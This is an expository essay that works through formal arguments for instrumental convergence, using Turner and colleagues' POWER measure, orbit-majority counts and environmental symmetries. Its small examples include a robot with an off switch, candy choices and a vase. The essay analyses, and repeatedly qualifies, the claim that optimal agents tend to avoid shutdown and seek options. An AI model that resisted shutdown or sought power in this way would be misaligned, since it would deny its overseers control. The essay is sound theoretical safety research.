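# Symmetry arguments for instrumental convergence: how to check them, and where the symmetry is missing

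## Background: the claim and the model in which it is tested

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different final goals. A machine for proving theorems and a machine for making paperclips will both get further if they stay operational, and both can use more electricity and more computers. For years people argued about this claim mostly in words. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a part of it, that in certain mathematical environments most goals favour the action that keeps more options open, and that avoiding shutdown is often such an action. The proofs rely on a symmetry: the futures that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the futures that follow the other. Once a few terms are defined, the reader can check for this symmetry by hand in a small environment.

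### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. These include self-improvement, protecting the system's own goals from change, self-protection and acquiring resources. Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, and the robot will act to prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the argument as a single conditional about chess.

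That conditional concerns one goal. Extending it from chess to systems in general takes a further step, which Omohundro words loosely. In the talk he holds that more resources help "for almost all goals", and that systems will preserve their goals apart from a few odd cases. One is an agent whose goal is for the goal stored in its memory to read zero for as long as possible, and which therefore does best by overwriting its goal. Omohundro sets this case aside as obscure and probably not something anyone would want to design. That is a fair point about what engineers would build, but it leaves open how many possible goals are odd in this way.

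The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do it. He calls instrumental values convergent if attaining them would raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which makes many intelligent agents likely to pursue them. He names five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He also qualifies them. For example, the argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

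Bostrom does not say how wide his "wide range" of final goals is, and just before he states the thesis he writes of "almost any final goal", which is a good deal stronger. This may not matter much for an informal argument, but it matters for a proof, because one can write down a goal to suit any behaviour. For example, an agent whose only goal is to be off will switch itself off at the first opportunity. There are infinitely many goals of that kind and infinitely many of the opposite kind, so counting them doesn't show which kind is more common. The philosophical draft *Instrumental Convergence?* starts from a superintelligent agent called Sia about whom we know nothing, so we have no given way to weigh her possible goals against each other. Anyone writing a proof has to decide what counts as a goal, which goals to include, and how to compare two infinite sets of them.

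Something can also be helpful without being the best thing to pursue. More money would help with nearly any project, but earning it first may waste time. Bostrom's thesis is about what would help, whereas Turner and colleagues ask which action is optimal. They treat an agent that always acts optimally as a stand-in for a highly intelligent one.

### A robot with three states

The model is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards. An MDP has finite sets of states and actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each state.

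Suppose a robot can be Ready, Working or Off, and has two actions, *run* and *stop*. From Ready, *run* leads to Working and *stop* leads to Off. From Working, *run* keeps the robot working and *stop* leads to Off. Once the robot is Off, neither action has any effect. These transitions are all certain. If the switch were faulty, *stop* might instead lead to Off with probability 0.9 and leave the robot where it was with probability 0.1.

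Working and Off are both one-state loops, meaning states the robot can stay in forever. Off is also terminal, because the robot cannot leave it. Ready is neither, because the robot leaves it at the first step.

The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment, which stays fixed. The reward function, here a list of three numbers, varies and represents the final goal. Omohundro's chess robot might have reward 1 for Working and 0 for Off. A robot built to save electricity might have the reverse. Reward depends only on the state the robot is in, so "finish the game before you switch off" can be a goal only if the states record whether the game is over.

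A policy is a rule that picks one action for each state. With two actions and three states, the robot has eight policies. We compare them by adding up their rewards over time, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ to the power *t*, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step ahead and 0.81 two steps ahead. The sum of all discounted rewards is the policy's value, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Each reward function has at least one optimal policy and may have several. If all three rewards are equal, all eight policies are optimal.

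As γ approaches 1, early rewards count for less and less relative to the endless rewards that follow. In the limit, only the average reward per step counts. The reward the robot received while Ready then no longer matters, and the result depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run.

### Visit distributions

The theorems describe a policy by its visit distribution, which is, for a given starting state, the discounted count of the steps the agent spends in each state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot stops at once. It is in Ready at step 0, which counts 1, and in Off at every later step, for a total count of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The value of the policy is the sum, over all states, of each state's count times its reward.

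Starting from Ready, the eight policies produce only three visit distributions. The policy's action in Working does not matter if the robot stops at once, and its action in Off never matters. The last two columns of the table give the value under two reward functions, with the rewards listed in the order Ready, Working, Off.

| What the robot does | Count for Ready | Count for Working | Count for Off | Value with rewards 1, 0.8, 0.4 | Value with rewards 1, 0.4, 0.8 |
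|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Runs for ever | 1 | 9 | 0 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Runs for one step, then stops | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 4.96 | 7.84 |

For example, running for ever has the value 1 × 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 under the reward function that gives Working the higher reward. The counts in every row add up to 10, and in general to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is in exactly one state at each step. If the transitions are random, the counts become expected counts and nothing else changes.

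The counts in the table depend only on the environment, and the reward function supplies only the weights. This reduces a question about infinitely many goals to one about three short lists of numbers.

Running for one step and then stopping is never the single best option in the table, and no choice of rewards would make it so. Its counts are a mixture of one tenth "runs for ever" and nine tenths "stops at once", so its value is the same mixture of their values and must lie between them. At other discount rates the shares are 1 − γ and γ, and the same argument applies. A visit distribution that is not the single best for any reward function is called dominated. Turner and colleagues prove that removing all the dominated distributions leaves the best attainable value unchanged for every reward function. They also show that the check for dominated distributions need not be repeated for every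 γ. If a distribution is the single best for some reward function at one discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, then at any other such rate one can construct a reward function under which the same policies are optimal, so it is the single best there too.

Counting dominated futures leads to wrong answers. Here it would give a majority of two to one for staying on, because the robot has two possible futures after *run* and one after *stop*. But one of the two futures after *run* is dominated, so it is never strictly the best. The choice is therefore between Working for ever and Off for ever, and a reward function strictly favours *run* exactly when it gives Working a higher reward than Off. Swapping those two rewards reverses the preference, as in the last two columns of the table. This pairs every reward function that favours *run* with one that favours *stop*, so the goals split evenly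 even though the robot can be shut down and has more possible futures if it stays on.

### POWER

The title of the paper by Turner and colleagues speaks of seeking power, and they define the term. They start from a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP the best attainable value from a state measures how well the agent can do by one goal. Averaging it over many goals, with some probability distribution over reward functions to supply the weights (a reward prior), gives a first measure of the state's power. The finished measure, which they write in capitals, adjusts that average:

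POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the best value attainable from state s under R, and R(s) is the reward of s itself.

POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and collects that reward whatever it does next. Without the subtraction, a state would look powerful merely for carrying a high reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Visit counts add up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and they keep growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The unadjusted average tends to grow with them. Removing the starting visit leaves a total of γ/(1 − γ), which the factor scales to exactly 1. POWER is therefore on the same scale as the reward for a single step, and it has a definite limit as γ approaches 1.

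Suppose the prior draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From Off the robot can only remain Off, whose reward is 1/2 on average, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. From Working it can collect the larger of the two states' rewards at every later step, which is 2/3 on average, so Working has a POWER of 2/3. Neither figure depends on γ, whereas the unadjusted averages for Working and Off are 6.5 and 5 at γ = 0.9, and 66.5 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues also give an intermediate case, a state where the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. The agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step, and the first state has a POWER of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

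All these figures depend on the prior. If it is certain that only Off carries a reward, Off has the highest possible POWER. The measure also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, which can overstate its power. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet few people would conclude that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They sketch a variant that uses only the policies the agent knows how to find.

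Turner and colleagues say that an action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. By that standard, *run* seeks more POWER than *stop* in the robot's environment, 2/3 against 1/2, but *run* is optimal for only half of the reward functions. Working has extra POWER because the robot can still go from there to Off, but it could also have gone to Off directly from Ready. An action that leads to more POWER can even be less likely to be optimal. In another small environment, with γ = 1 and the same even prior, Turner and colleagues compare an action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 with one that leads to 2/3. The first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

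So a high POWER does not settle whether, in a given environment, most reward functions favour one of two particular actions over the other. Someone with a practical worry wants to know this, for example when one action lets an operator switch the system off and the other prevents it.

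## Defining "most reward functions" by swapping states

There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by sorting them into finite groups. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they contain the same rewards and differ only in which state gets which. Within a group, one can count how many members favour each action.

### Candy now, or a choice later

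Suppose an agent can take candy now or wait, and if it waits, it can then choose between chocolate and a hug. Candy, Chocolate and Hug are terminal states, so the agent stays forever in whichever it picks. Suppose also that only the average reward per step counts, which is the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The rewards of the starting and waiting states then don't affect the best action, which is the one that leads to the highest of the other three rewards.

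There are six ways of assigning the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Take the candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Take the candy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Wait, then choose chocolate |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Wait, then choose chocolate |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Wait, then choose the hug |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait, then choose the hug |

Waiting is best in four of the six assignments, because the highest reward, 10, falls on each outcome twice, and an agent can reach two of the three outcomes only by waiting. Any three different numbers would give the same split. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the same count for Pac-Man, where death by ghost replaces the candy, and a cherry and an apple replace the chocolate and the hug.

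The table leaves out the starting state and the waiting state because their rewards don't affect which choice is best. Five different rewards can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. The two omitted states can receive their rewards in 20 ways, and each leaves six arrangements of the other three, which split as in the table. So waiting is best in 80 arrangements and candy in 40.

### Permutations, orbits and ties

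A permutation relabels the states, changing which state gets which reward but leaving the environment as it was. If it sends Candy to Chocolate, Chocolate receives the reward that Candy had. An involution is a permutation that only swaps pairs of states, so applying it twice restores the original rewards. Swapping Candy and Chocolate is an involution. Moving Candy's reward to Chocolate, Chocolate's to Hug and Hug's to Candy is a permutation but not an involution, because it has to be applied three times to restore the original rewards.

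The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained from it by permuting the states. Every reward function lies in exactly one orbit. If a reward function gives each of *n* states a different reward, its orbit has *n*! members. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller, because several permutations produce the same reward function. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others has an orbit of *n* members.

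An action has an orbit majority over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. A reward function strictly favours an action if that action is optimal and the other is not, so a reward function that makes both optimal counts for neither.

If the rewards for the three outcomes are 10, 10 and 0, for example, there are only three arrangements. When candy gets the 0, waiting is strictly better. In the other two arrangements, candy ties with one of the later outcomes, so both actions are optimal. The count is therefore one to zero in favour of waiting, although waiting is strictly better in only a third of the arrangements. If all the rewards are equal, the orbit has a single member, in which the two actions tie, and the count of zero to zero still satisfies the definition.

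Turner and colleagues prove that if an action has an orbit majority, at least half of each orbit favours it at least weakly. All the ties count, and so does at least half of the rest. Because of those ties, an orbit majority doesn't guarantee that half of each orbit strictly favours the action.

An even split also counts as a "majority" under this definition. In the environment of the robot with an off switch, the goals split evenly, so *run* and *stop* each have an orbit majority over the other. To show that one action is ahead, one must also show that the reverse claim fails in at least one orbit. The theorems in the 2021 paper have a second clause for this, which applies, roughly, when the larger branch offers a non-dominated future beyond those needed to copy the smaller one. In the candy example, chocolate is enough to match the candy, and the hug is the extra future.

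### Why the smaller branch cannot win the count

The candy example has few enough arrangements to list them all, but ten states have more than three million. The general proof pairs up reward functions instead of listing every arrangement.

Suppose the agent has to choose between two branches, a smaller and a larger one. Suppose also that there is an involution φ which turns every future in the smaller branch into a future in the larger one. This is an environmental symmetry, and the next section gives the exact conditions for one. Take any reward function R that strictly favours the smaller branch, and write φR for the reward function that results from swapping its rewards according to φ. The proof consists of one chain of inequalities:

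best of larger under φR ≥ best of smaller under R > best of larger under R ≥ best of smaller under φR

The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours the smaller branch. The first holds because a future's value stays the same when the same states are swapped in both its visit counts and the rewards, so the copy of a future has the same value under φR as the original has under R. The larger branch contains a copy of every future in the smaller one, so its best value under φR is at least as high as the smaller branch's best value under R.

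The last inequality follows from the same argument in reverse. Under φR, each future in the smaller branch has the value that its copy has under R. That copy is in the larger branch, so its value under R is at most that of the best future in that branch.

The chain implies that φR strictly favours the larger branch, and φR is in the same orbit as R because it is a permutation of R. Applying φ twice recovers the original reward function, so φ never maps two different reward functions to the same one. Each reward function in the orbit that favours the smaller branch therefore has its own partner that favours the larger branch, so at least as many reward functions in the orbit favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

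The last inequality needs φ to be an involution. Suppose we compare only candy and chocolate, with rewards of 5 for candy, 0 for chocolate and 10 for the hug. The three-way rotation described above moves candy's 5 to chocolate, chocolate's 0 to the hug and the hug's 10 to candy, so candy beats chocolate both before and after the rotation. Swapping candy and chocolate instead always reverses the preference.

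Turner and colleagues state the counting step for any two quantities that a permutation reverses in this way, so they can use it for POWER as well as for optimal actions. They also apply it to reward priors, and a single reward function is the special case where the prior gives that function a probability of 1. Suppose someone believes that exactly one of the three outcomes carries a reward, and gives candy a probability of 0.7, chocolate 0.2 and the hug 0.1. Under this prior, candy is more likely to be optimal than waiting. Permuting the prior gives six versions, and candy is more likely to be optimal than waiting in only two of them.

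### No orbit is an exception

Showing that half of all reward functions favour an action would be a weaker result. That statement requires a way of measuring an infinite set, and it can be true even when a clear majority of the reward functions in some orbits favour a different action.

Suppose one action leads to a hug for certain, and the other leads to candy or chocolate with equal probability. The hug is the better choice if its reward is higher than the average of the other two. If all three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, the hug is better with probability 1/2, because replacing every reward *r* with 10 − *r* reverses the preference and leaves the distribution unchanged. But if the three values are fixed at 0, 4 and 10, the hug is better only when it gets the 10, which happens in two of the six ways to assign them. If they are 0, 6 and 10, the hug is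 also better when it gets the 6, which makes four of the six. So neither action has an orbit majority, although each is better with probability 1/2 over all reward functions.

An orbit majority rules out any such list of rewards. Whatever numbers a designer chooses, even if some are equal, at least as many arrangements strictly favour the larger branch as strictly favour the smaller one. The weaker statement then follows for any prior that treats all states alike, such as an IID prior, which draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution.

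Turner has compared this to Minesweeper, in which some tiles on a board hide mines. A player who knows only that half the tiles hide mines can hope that all the mines are on the right, and click on the left. Suppose the player learns instead that for every tile, either that tile or its reflection across the board's diagonal hides a mine. Then the mines can't all be on the right. But they could still all lie on one side of the diagonal, and a player who knew which side could safely click on the other.

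Two orbit majorities also cannot be combined, because the two claims may hold for different reward functions in the orbit. In the table above, chocolate has a higher reward than candy in three rows and the hug has a higher reward than chocolate in three rows, but both are true in only one row. Turner and colleagues warn of the same problem with POWER comparisons, since the reward priors under which one comparison holds need not be the ones under which the next holds.

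### More copies, larger majorities

The pairing argument uses one swap and gives a bound of one half. In the candy example, two swaps, Candy with Chocolate and Candy with Hug, together turn the two arrangements that favour candy into four different arrangements that favour waiting. The 2021 paper raised the question of whether a million such swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli prove that they do, provided the swaps lead to separate copies.

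Suppose the larger branch contains *n* copies of the smaller one, each with its own involution that leaves the other copies in place. Take a reward function that strictly favours the smaller branch and apply the swap for one of the copies. That copy now has the smaller branch's old value, while the other copies keep their own values, which were lower. The swapped copy is therefore strictly better than all the others, so two different swaps never give the same result. Each reward function that strictly favours the smaller branch thus has *n* partners that strictly favour the larger one, and no two of these functions share a partner. In every orbit, at least *n* times as many reward functions strictly favour the larger branch as strictly favour the smaller. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the orbit therefore favours the larger branch at least weakly.

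The number of copies matters here, not the number of swaps. Suppose the agent could have candy or cake now, or chocolate or a hug later. One involution swaps candy with chocolate and cake with the hug. Another swaps candy with the hug and cake with chocolate. Both produce the same copy. If the four rewards are all different, each action leads to the highest one in 12 of the 24 arrangements, so the split is even.

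The version for Markov decision processes is theorem D.11 in the appendix of Turner and Tadepalli. It applies when only long-run average reward counts, and it compares two sets of long-run distributions, where a long-run distribution is the share of time a policy spends in each state over an endless run. Both sets must be attainable from the agent's present state. The theorem has two conditions:

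- The larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, in the sense just described.
- The distributions in the two sets share no states with any other non-dominated long-run distribution that the agent could attain.

If both hold, then in every orbit the larger set is strictly favoured at least *n* times as often as the smaller.

The second condition is needed because a swap can also change the value of a third option. Suppose the agent can keep candy forever, keep chocolate forever, or alternate between chocolate and a hug. With rewards of 6 for candy, 0 for chocolate and 10 for the hug, candy is best, since alternating earns 5 on average. Swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate makes alternating best, because it now earns 8 on average and chocolate earns only 6. Over all six arrangements of these rewards, candy is best in three, chocolate in two and alternating in one. So candy is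 best more often than chocolate in this orbit, even though swapping the two states turns one option into the other.

The result is easy to apply to one-state loops. If the agent can reach *k* loops of one kind and at least *n* × *k* others, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than the first *k*. The second condition holds automatically because the agent must end up either in one of the first *k* loops or somewhere else.

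Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with an eight-state environment from the 2021 paper. From the starting state, the agent can go up to a terminal state, or left or right into regions that together contain three other one-state loops. The earlier result guaranteed that avoiding the terminal state is average-optimal for at least half of every orbit. The new result raises this to at least three quarters because there are three other loops.

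A direct count for one orbit agrees with this. Suppose one state has reward 1 and the other seven have 0. If the reward is on the terminal state, going up is best. Avoiding the terminal state is best if the reward is on one of the other three loops, or on a fifth state on the left that the agent can visit at every other step. The agent only passes through the remaining three states, so a reward there doesn't affect the average and everything ties. The count is therefore four to one in favor of avoiding the terminal state, with three ties, which is slightly better than the guaranteed three to one.

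In larger environments the guarantee could be very lopsided. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die at once, but they do not count the states. For the theorem to give that figure, the game would need 999,999 one-state loops besides a single "game over" state.

The theorem also counts only whole copies of the smaller set. If the smaller set has two outcomes and the larger has three, only one copy fits, so the guaranteed ratio is one to one. If the five outcomes are one-state loops with five different rewards, a direct count gives three to two. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that fractional ratios like this hold much more generally, but they do not prove it.

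### Equal weight for every arrangement

All of these counts give every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is a choice, and that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. In their discussion, they also note that designers usually try to write down a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be right, but it is a conjecture about designers, and the proof provides no evidence for or against it.

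In the candy example, someone who wants the agent to take the candy will give candy the highest reward. Their reward function is then in one of the first two rows of the table, and the other four rows don't affect what the agent does. The same would be true with a million outcomes behind waiting and one candy. Only about one arrangement in a million would favour the candy, but writing one down would still take no effort.

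Turner and Tadepalli remark that when every state can have any reward at all, a typical reward function would look like "random noise" to a human. A sensible reward function gives similar rewards to similar states, and most permutations destroy that pattern, so its orbit contains many reward functions that nobody would write on purpose. The count would be a fair guide if someone knew which rewards a designer had used but not which states they were attached to, or if the designer's mistakes scattered the rewards at random. Real mistakes are probably less random than that and may well leave most of the pattern in place.

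## Checking for a symmetry that holds at every discount rate

The candy example assumed that only the average reward per step counts. At a discount rate below 1, the reward of the waiting state also matters, as does the one-step delay there before the agent gets the chocolate or the hug. Turner and colleagues prove two results that hold at every discount rate. Proposition 6.6 compares states, and proposition 6.9 compares actions. Both require futures in the two branches to match step by step, which one can check by hand in a small environment.

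### The two propositions

F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s, and F(s | a) is the subset produced by policies that take action a in s. A set X contains a copy of a set Y if a single involution turns every visit distribution in Y into one in X. The same involution must work at every γ.

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, s and s′. Suppose F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated members of F(s′). Then, for every γ from 0 to 1 and every bounded reward prior (one whose rewards all lie between two fixed numbers), at least as many priors in that prior's orbit give s strictly more POWER than s′ as give it strictly less. If F(s) also has a non-dominated member outside that copy, the same claim with s and s′ swapped is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

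Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. It assumes that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). Two conclusions follow, each with its own condition:

- Action a tends to seek more POWER if the agent can never return to s after taking a′. At every γ from 0 to 1 and in the orbit of every bounded reward prior, at least as many priors give strictly more average POWER to the states that a leads to as to the states that a′ leads to.
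- Action a tends to be optimal if the agent, starting from s, can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions in s. (Any action with the same transition probabilities as a or a′ counts as the same action.) At every γ from 0 to 1 and in the orbit of every reward prior, bounded or not, at least as many priors make a strictly more likely to be optimal than a′ as make it strictly less likely. If the prior is certain of one reward function, this is the orbit majority defined earlier.

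If F(s | a) also has a member that is outside the copy and non-dominated among all of F(s), then the reverse of each conclusion is false at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The conditions differ because POWER and optimality depend on different sets of policies. The POWER of the next state depends on every policy the agent could follow from there. If the agent can return to s, some of those policies take a when it does. F(s | a′) excludes them because its policies always take a′ at s, so the copy would cover only part of what counts towards POWER.

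Whether an action is optimal depends on every action available in s. If a third action led into one of the two branches by another route, swapping the rewards would also change that action's value. Action a would still tend to seek more POWER, provided the agent could not return to s after a′, but proposition 6.9 would no longer imply that a tends to be optimal.

### The check, step by step

1. List the visit distributions after each of the two actions, starting from the state where the agent chooses. Call the action with the smaller set a′ and the other one a.
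2. Cross out any visit distribution after a′ that is never the single best even among those after a′. Cross out nothing on the list for a.
3. Look for one involution that turns everything left on the list for a′ into something on the list for a. It must leave the starting state in place, along with every state that the agent cannot reach through a or a′.
4. Test the two reachability conditions separately: whether the agent can return to the starting state after a′, and whether any other action leads into either branch.
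5. Read off the conclusions whose conditions hold. Then look for a non-dominated visit distribution after a that the copy does not use. If there is one, a is strictly ahead in at least one orbit.

As stated, Proposition 6.9 requires a copy of the whole list for a′. But the lemmas from which Turner and colleagues derive it need only a copy of the non-dominated part, so step 2 is valid. The starting state must stay in place because, at γ = 0, every visit distribution consists of a single visit to that state.

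### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues' first example is the eight-state environment mentioned above. We can treat its left and right regions as rooms and its terminal state as shutdown. Below, a prime on a state's letter marks the matching state in the right room.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | A (by going left), A′ (by going right), Off (by going up) |
| A | B, C |
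| B | B, C |
| C | B |
| A′ | B′, C′ |
| B′ | B′, C′ |
| C′ | B′, C′ |
| Off | Off |

The rooms differ in one respect. The agent can stay in C′ for ever, but from C it has to go back to B.

Going left allows four visit distributions. Each has a count of 1 for Start and γ for A, so the table shows only the other two states in the room.

| After going left to A | Count for B | Count for C |
|---|---|---|
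| B for ever | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| B and C in turn, B first | γ²/(1 − γ²) | γ³/(1 − γ²) |
| C once, then B for ever | γ³/(1 − γ) | γ² |
| C and B in turn, C first | γ³/(1 − γ²) | γ²/(1 − γ²) |

Going right allows the same four with primes on the letters, and two more. One is C′ for ever, which gives C′ a count of γ²/(1 − γ). The other is B′ once and then C′ for ever, which gives B′ a count of γ² and C′ a count of γ³/(1 − γ).

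The involution swaps A with A′, B with B′ and C with C′, and leaves Start and Off in place. It turns each row of the table into a visit distribution after going right, so the right branch contains a copy of the left one. The agent can't return to Start after going left, and it can enter the two rooms only by going left or right from Start. Both conditions of proposition 6.9 therefore hold, so at every discount rate going right tends to seek more POWER than going left and tends to be optimal. The reverse claims are false because the copy leaves out the future in which the agent stays in C′ for ever, which is the single best future if only C′ carries a reward.

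Step 2 would have shortened the work. In the left room, only B for ever and the alternation that begins with C can be the single best, so only those two need a match. The dominated futures on the right still have to be kept, because the match for the left alternation is one of them. It is an alternation between B′ and C′, which is dominated because the agent can stay in the better of the two. Crossing out the dominated futures on the right would leave only B′ for ever and C′ for ever, and no relabelling turns an alternation between two states into a permanent stay in one.

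Counting two orbits by hand shows how large the majority is. If one state has reward 1 and the other seven have 0, three arrangements favour left and three favour right. If two states have reward 0 and the other six have 1, the agent can collect 1 at every step after going left only if A and B both have reward 1, and after going right only if A′ and at least one of B′ and C′ do. Of the 28 arrangements, 11 strictly favour right over left, 6 strictly favour left over right, and 9 are ties between the two. In the remaining 2, the agent does best by going to Off. Both counts hold at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

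### POWER in the two rooms

Under the uniform prior used earlier for the robot, Off and B′ have the same POWER as the robot's Off and Working states. B is the intermediate case mentioned there, and Turner and colleagues give a formula for it:

| State | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, in the left room | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| B′, in the right room | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

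The formula for B comes from comparing two plans. If the agent stays in B, it collects R(B) at every later step. If it alternates, it visits C first, and on POWER's scale C has weight 1/(1 + γ) and B has weight γ/(1 + γ). The better plan has value (M + γR(B))/(1 + γ), where M is the larger of R(B) and R(C). On average, M is 2/3 and R(B) is 1/2, which gives the formula.

When γ is close to 0, B has almost as much POWER as B′, because the agent cares only about the next step and can spend it in the better of the two states. As γ approaches 1, B's POWER falls to 7/12, because the agent can be in C only half the time.

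Proposition 6.6 gives the same ordering without any calculation. From B the agent can stay or alternate, and from B′ it can also move to C′ and stay there. The proposition also covers priors for which nobody has worked out the averages. Comparing going left with going right requires the POWER of A and A′, because those are the states the actions lead to. Here these equal the values for B and B′, because from A the agent again chooses between B for ever and an alternation that begins with C.

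### One extra step

Turner and colleagues write that these two propositions apply only given "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries". The symmetries are hard to satisfy because a future and its copy must put the agent in corresponding states with the same probability at every step, not just end up in similar places. The visit count for a state is a sum of powers of γ, where the coefficient of γ to the power *t* is the probability that the agent is in that state at step *t*. Two such sums are equal at every γ only if all their coefficients are equal.

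Suppose a corridor, D, lies between Start and A′. The right room is unchanged, but the agent enters it one step later. The future "A, then B forever" visits three states, counting Start. Every future on the right now visits at least four: Start, D, A′ and at least one of B′ and C′. A permutation of the states can't change how many states a future visits, so the right branch no longer contains a copy of the left one.

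The propositions give sufficient conditions, so a failed match doesn't by itself prove that the majority has gone, but in this case it has. Suppose the rewards are as above, with 0 on two states and 1 on the other states, which now number seven. Right is still strictly favoured over left in 11 arrangements, but a 0 on D now also lowers the value of going right, so the number of arrangements in which left is strictly favoured rises from 6 to 12. These counts hold at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The right room still offers more than the left room, but the agent has to pass through one more state to reach it, and that state may have a low reward.

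A delay of this kind also affects shutdown in the original environment, without the corridor. Going up takes the agent to Off at step 1, where it stays. Going right takes it to A′ at step 1, and it can't settle anywhere until step 2. The future after going up visits two states, and every future after going right visits at least three, so the check fails. With two 0s and six 1s, 7 arrangements strictly favour going up and 6 strictly favour going right.

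That result concerns one particular way of staying on. If we count left and right together as "staying on", 7 arrangements in the same orbit strictly favour staying on and 2 shutdown. But proposition 6.9 does not establish that either room tends to beat shutdown at every discount rate, even in the environment that introduces the theory. Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown relies on a weaker match, which leaves out everything the agent passes through on the way and applies only when long-run average reward is what matters.

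### The vase

Turner and colleagues also apply proposition 6.9 informally to a robot moving through a room containing a vase. They write that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it would strictly reduce the available options. They do not list the room's states or transitions.

In a 2021 online debate about the paper, a critic objected that this count is wrong. If every state records whether the vase is intact or broken, we can swap the rewards of each pair of states that differ only in that label. The swap turns a reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, and vice versa. It leaves reward functions that ignore the vase unchanged. So as many reward functions favour a broken vase as an intact one, and many favour neither.

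Turner replied that a robot with an intact vase can do everything that a robot with a broken vase can do, with the vase intact instead of broken, and can also break the vase later. He conceded that he had stated the claim too loosely, and narrowed it to the robot's next action: most reward functions do not make it optimal to break the vase immediately, though many may make it optimal to break it eventually. The word "immediately" appears in both the published paper and the version of the argument in Turner's doctoral thesis, Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The critic answered that swapping the labels refutes the narrower claim too.

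A small model separates the two claims. The robot moves from Start to a hall and then to the end of the room, where it stays. It can break the vase on the way into the hall, on the way to the end, or never. The model has four states besides Start, because the vase can be intact or broken at each of the two later locations. If the robot breaks the vase on the way into the hall, it has one possible future; otherwise it has two, because it can still break the vase on the way to the end. Swapping "intact" and "broken" at both locations turns the future after an immediate break into the one where the vase survives. Both reachability conditions hold, so leaving the vase alone at the first step tends to be optimal.

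There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the five states. At γ = 0.9, the best policies for these assignments divide as follows.

| What the best policy does | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| Never breaks the vase | 60 |
| Breaks it at the second step | 30 |
| Breaks it at once | 30 |

The critic is right that the vase ends up intact in 60 of the 120 arrangements and broken in the other 60. Turner is also right that the robot's first action leaves the vase alone in 90 of the 120. Swapping the labels doesn't always reverse the first action, because it reverses the robot's preferences but still leaves the robot unable to mend a broken vase. For example, the swap turns a robot that breaks the vase at the second step into one that never breaks it, and neither breaks it at the first step.

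However, the narrower claim also depends on how the room is modelled. If the hall is removed, the robot goes straight from Start to a state with an intact vase or one with a broken vase. It can stay in either state forever, and it can still break an intact vase later. This model has the same form as the one with the off switch. Breaking the vase later is dominated, because a robot that prefers the broken vase does best to break it at once. The goals split evenly, and the critic's objection holds for the first action as well. An intact vase gives the robot more options in both models, but those extra options produce a strict majority only if breaking the vase later is the single best plan for some reward function.

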